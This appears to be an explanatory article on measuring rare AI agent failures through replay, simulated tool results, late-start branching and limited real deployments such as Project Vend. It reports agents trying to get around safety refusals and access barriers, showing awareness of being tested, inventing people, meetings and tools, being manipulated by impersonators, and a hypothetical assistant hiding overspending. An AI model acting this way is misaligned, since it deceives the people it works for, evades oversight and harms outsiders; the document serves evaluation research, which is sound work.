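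Replay can't find failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million conversations.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's conversations. When the team used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Estimates with that error are still accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

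### Replaying agents' work

An agent's next response may involve hundreds of tool calls, and each can read or change something outside the conversation. Evaluators often can't recreate all the systems those calls use exactly. If they let an unreleased model use the live systems instead, it could cause the harm they want to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model invent the tool results, with four aids:

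- The original run, so that an identical call gets an identical result, including any connection failure.
- The codebase as it was at the time, in a container where the simulator can run commands.
- A searchable collection of tool calls and results from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services.

They tested this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex. GPT-5.5 continued work recorded with GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 supplied the tool results. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared each simulated ending with the real one. The simulated endings' win rate for realism was 11.6% without the aids and 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected by chance.

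The result was a little weaker for a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks in which the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced that traffic, so some of the gap may come from Astra itself rather than the simulation.

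A manufacturer could replay its purchasing in the same way if it had kept its mail and files as they stood at each moment. The supplier's website would be harder to use in the replay because read-only access shows today's stock and prices, which may contradict an order from last March.

### Why one response is not enough

Replay stops after a single response. This seems to matter little for chats, because OpenAI's estimates did not improve meaningfully in preliminary experiments that simulated several responses. In agent work a response can be long, but the replay still ends before anyone reacts to it, and the next replay starts from a different recording.

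Suppose a new purchasing model fails to log its order on 20% of Mondays, and half of those omissions lead it to order the same cable again on Tuesday. In real use, 10% of weeks would begin with a double order. A replay of Monday can catch the missing log entry. But the recordings come from the old model, which always logged its orders, so every recorded Tuesday starts with a complete log and the double order never happens. To see it, the evaluator has to start the new model's Tuesday from the log that model left on Monday.

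### Starting on Thursday

An evaluator who wants to see more than one response can prepare the office up to Wednesday evening and simulate only Thursday and Friday. The saved state is called a checkpoint, and each continuation from it is a branch. The checkpoint has to include the following:

- the data of every service and the record of past events
- the simulated clock and all events that are still due
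- the state of the random number generators
- each colleague's private facts and promises
- the agent's files, notes and conversation history

If the list of due events is missing, for example, Friday's delivery will never arrive.

OpenAI uses late starts in two tests that begin just after something has blocked the agent. In one, a second model has refused a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In the other, the agent has met a barrier in its environment, such as an access error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Neither test measures how often agents meet such barriers in ordinary work, which an evaluator needs for an overall rate:

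P(failure) = P(situation) × P(failure in that situation)

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often the purchasing assistant overspends by Wednesday and then hides it. The evaluator runs 100 full weeks, and the assistant overspends in five. The evaluator then starts 20 branches from Wednesday evening in each of those five weeks, and the assistant hides the overspending in 20 of the 100 branches. The estimate is 5% × 20%, or 1% of weeks. At the earlier price of $366 a week, the full weeks cost $36,600 and the branches about $14,600. Seeing 20 such cases without branching would take about 2,000 full weeks and cost $732,000. The cheaper estimate is much rougher because it depends on only five overspent budgets.

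### What a late start saves

The first three days of the purchasing assistant's week cost about $220, and the last two cost about $146. If 300 suitable histories already exist to replace the first three days, 300 runs of the last two days cost $44,000, compared with $110,000 for full weeks. Each run takes 5.8 hours of wall-clock time instead of 14.4.

If the evaluator has to produce the histories, it is tempting to make only a few and start many branches from each. But branches from the same Wednesday tend to end alike. Let m be the number of branches per history and ρ the correlation between their results, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The cost of as much information as one independent week provides is then

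($220/m + $146) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With one branch per history, this is $366, the price of a full week. If ρ is 0.2, two or three branches lower it to about $307, but ten raise it to about $470. If ρ is only 0.02, ten branches cost about $200. The evaluator can estimate ρ with a small pilot before deciding how many branches to use.

A late start also reduces the number of contradictions, because the evaluator can check and repair the first three days before any tested agent sees them. If each turn has a 0.1% chance of introducing a contradiction, 45% of the two-day endings will have none, compared with 13.5% of full weeks. The gain is smaller if contradictions arise between pairs of statements, because Thursday's statements can still contradict Monday's. With a one-in-a-million chance of contradiction per pair, about 28% of the endings would have none.

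### The bias of a borrowed past

If an older model produced the first three days of activity, the tested model starts the fourth day with whatever files and unfinished work the older model left. A careful model may have to deal with a mess it would never have made, and a careless one may inherit well-organized files. Because both start from the same state, the test can miss much of the difference between them.

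The agent's memory causes a similar problem. By Wednesday evening the full history is too long for most current Claude models, so the agent has to start from a summary. If the older model wrote the summary, it also chose what to leave out. The tested model may notice that notes written in its name don't sound like it, and some models may take this as a sign that they are being tested.

Using real records avoids invented events, and real search results made a predicted web shop much more accurate in the experiments described earlier. But a company's records contain only what it saw. They show that the supplier confirmed 800 metres of cable, but not how much it had left, so the simulator has to guess the stock before it can respond to Thursday's order.

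Evaluators can measure the bias by comparing the same model's results when it starts from its own checkpoints and from another model's. Williams and colleagues did this for single chat responses and found that the other model's past changed the rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. The effect could be larger or smaller after two days of work.

### A real shop in an office

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Because the fridge was real, nobody had to simulate it or keep its contents consistent with what customers found there.

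Other parts of the trial were staged. Anthropic reports that the email tool couldn't send real emails and that Andon Labs secretly played the wholesalers. Claudius was also told that it was talking to customers by email and discovered that this was false, so the trial was not fully coherent even though its customers and goods were real.

The shop lost money. Claudius turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After a customer pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it sensibly announced the end of discount codes but brought them back within days, a reversal that a one-day test would have missed.

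On 31 March Claudius invented a conversation with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody by that name worked. By the next morning it was promising to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff, then invented a meeting in which they explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this and couldn't rerun the day to find out.

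### What customers added

Agents running the simulated vending machine in Vending-Bench had already lost track of what was happening. But the simulation used equations to calculate what customers bought, so no customer could argue with the agent. In the real shops, customers caused many of the failures.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. One agent sold $50 credits for $1 each during a "happy hour", and a customer bought 1,000 of them, a loss of $49,000 on paper. Other customers copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only names, so it could not tell the two profiles apart. The designers of a simulated office would probably have given everyone a unique name and missed this weakness.

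Agents also invented things to please people. One running on GPT-5 made up a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart and described its inputs. Agents that worked together made each other's language more dramatic over time. When people at Andon Labs were slow to issue refunds, one agent filled its notes with pointless tasks about a payment "apocalypse".

The second phase of Project Vend used newer models and better tools, and added a second agent as chief executive. It failed in ways that few scriptwriters would have thought of. Both agents were ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. In a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague convinced Claudius without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for that name. When the colleague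 proposed changing it to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in. The chief executive agent cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

These trials then improved the simulation. The dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands in *Vending-Bench 2* come from experience with the real machines.

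The types of failure are more useful to other companies than the failure rate, because staff at AI companies enjoy fooling an agent. According to Andon Labs, they usually tried several times a day at each site. A manufacturer's accountants would probably try less often, though a dishonest supplier might try harder.

### Slow, unrepeatable and sometimes harmful

Real activity cannot be sped up, so the seven vending machines would need about 43 weeks to produce 300 machine-weeks. Those weeks would not be independent, because the same customers come back and learn which tricks work.

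Evaluators also can't repeat a real week with only the model changed. In the second phase of Project Vend, weekly losses largely disappeared, but Anthropic had changed the models, instructions and tools. Its employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Nobody can tell from this record how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

A real setting needs no computing to simulate, but it may cost money to use. In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent, Luna, $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). One month's rent would pay for about 20 simulated weeks of the purchasing assistant. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna hired two people but failed to schedule anyone for the opening day. By September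 the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs limits the harm by keeping people between the agents and the outside world. The MacBook orders did not go through because a person has to approve every purchase. Luna's staff work for Andon Labs itself, with guaranteed pay, and a café the company runs in Sweden passed a labour inspection, Fortune (2026) reports.

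These precautions protect staff and money better than they protect outsiders. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) objects that the agent running an Andon Labs café often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own mistakes, and submitted a document that the police had to send back. He considers it unethical to take people's time this way, and wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders.

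Requiring human approval can also distort the test. A reviewer at Andon Labs stopped an email in which an agent tried to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a customer who was pretending to have a $1 million budget. If nobody tells the agent that an email was blocked, it will wrongly believe the email was sent and wait for a reply that can't come. If somebody does tell it, the agent learns that a person is checking its messages and may behave more carefully than it would alone.

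### The purchasing assistant under each method

The table uses the prices from the cost estimate above. The replay figure assumes that the model reads 60,000 uncached tokens of history each turn and that another model predicts the result.

| | Full simulation | Replay | Late start | Limited real deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Five simulated days, or a year in a simple shop | One response, from any point in the record | Two simulated days after a prepared three-day history | Weeks or months, at the speed of real life |
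| Coherence | Contradictions can arise on every turn | The past is real, but new tool results may clash with it | Evaluators can check the first three days in advance | Real goods and people supply it, but staged parts and blocked messages can break it |
| Repeatability | Good, apart from the models' own randomness | Good, while the records and simulator stay the same | Good, and branches can differ in one chosen detail | Poor, because people learn and conditions change |
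| Cost | $366 a week, plus building the world | About $0.60 a turn, plus keeping and cleaning the records | $146, plus the history | About $108 a week for the agent, plus goods, wages and supervision |
| Risk | Low if the world is sealed off | Exposure of private records | Low, with the same privacy risk if the history is real | Lost money, broken laws and wasted time for outsiders |
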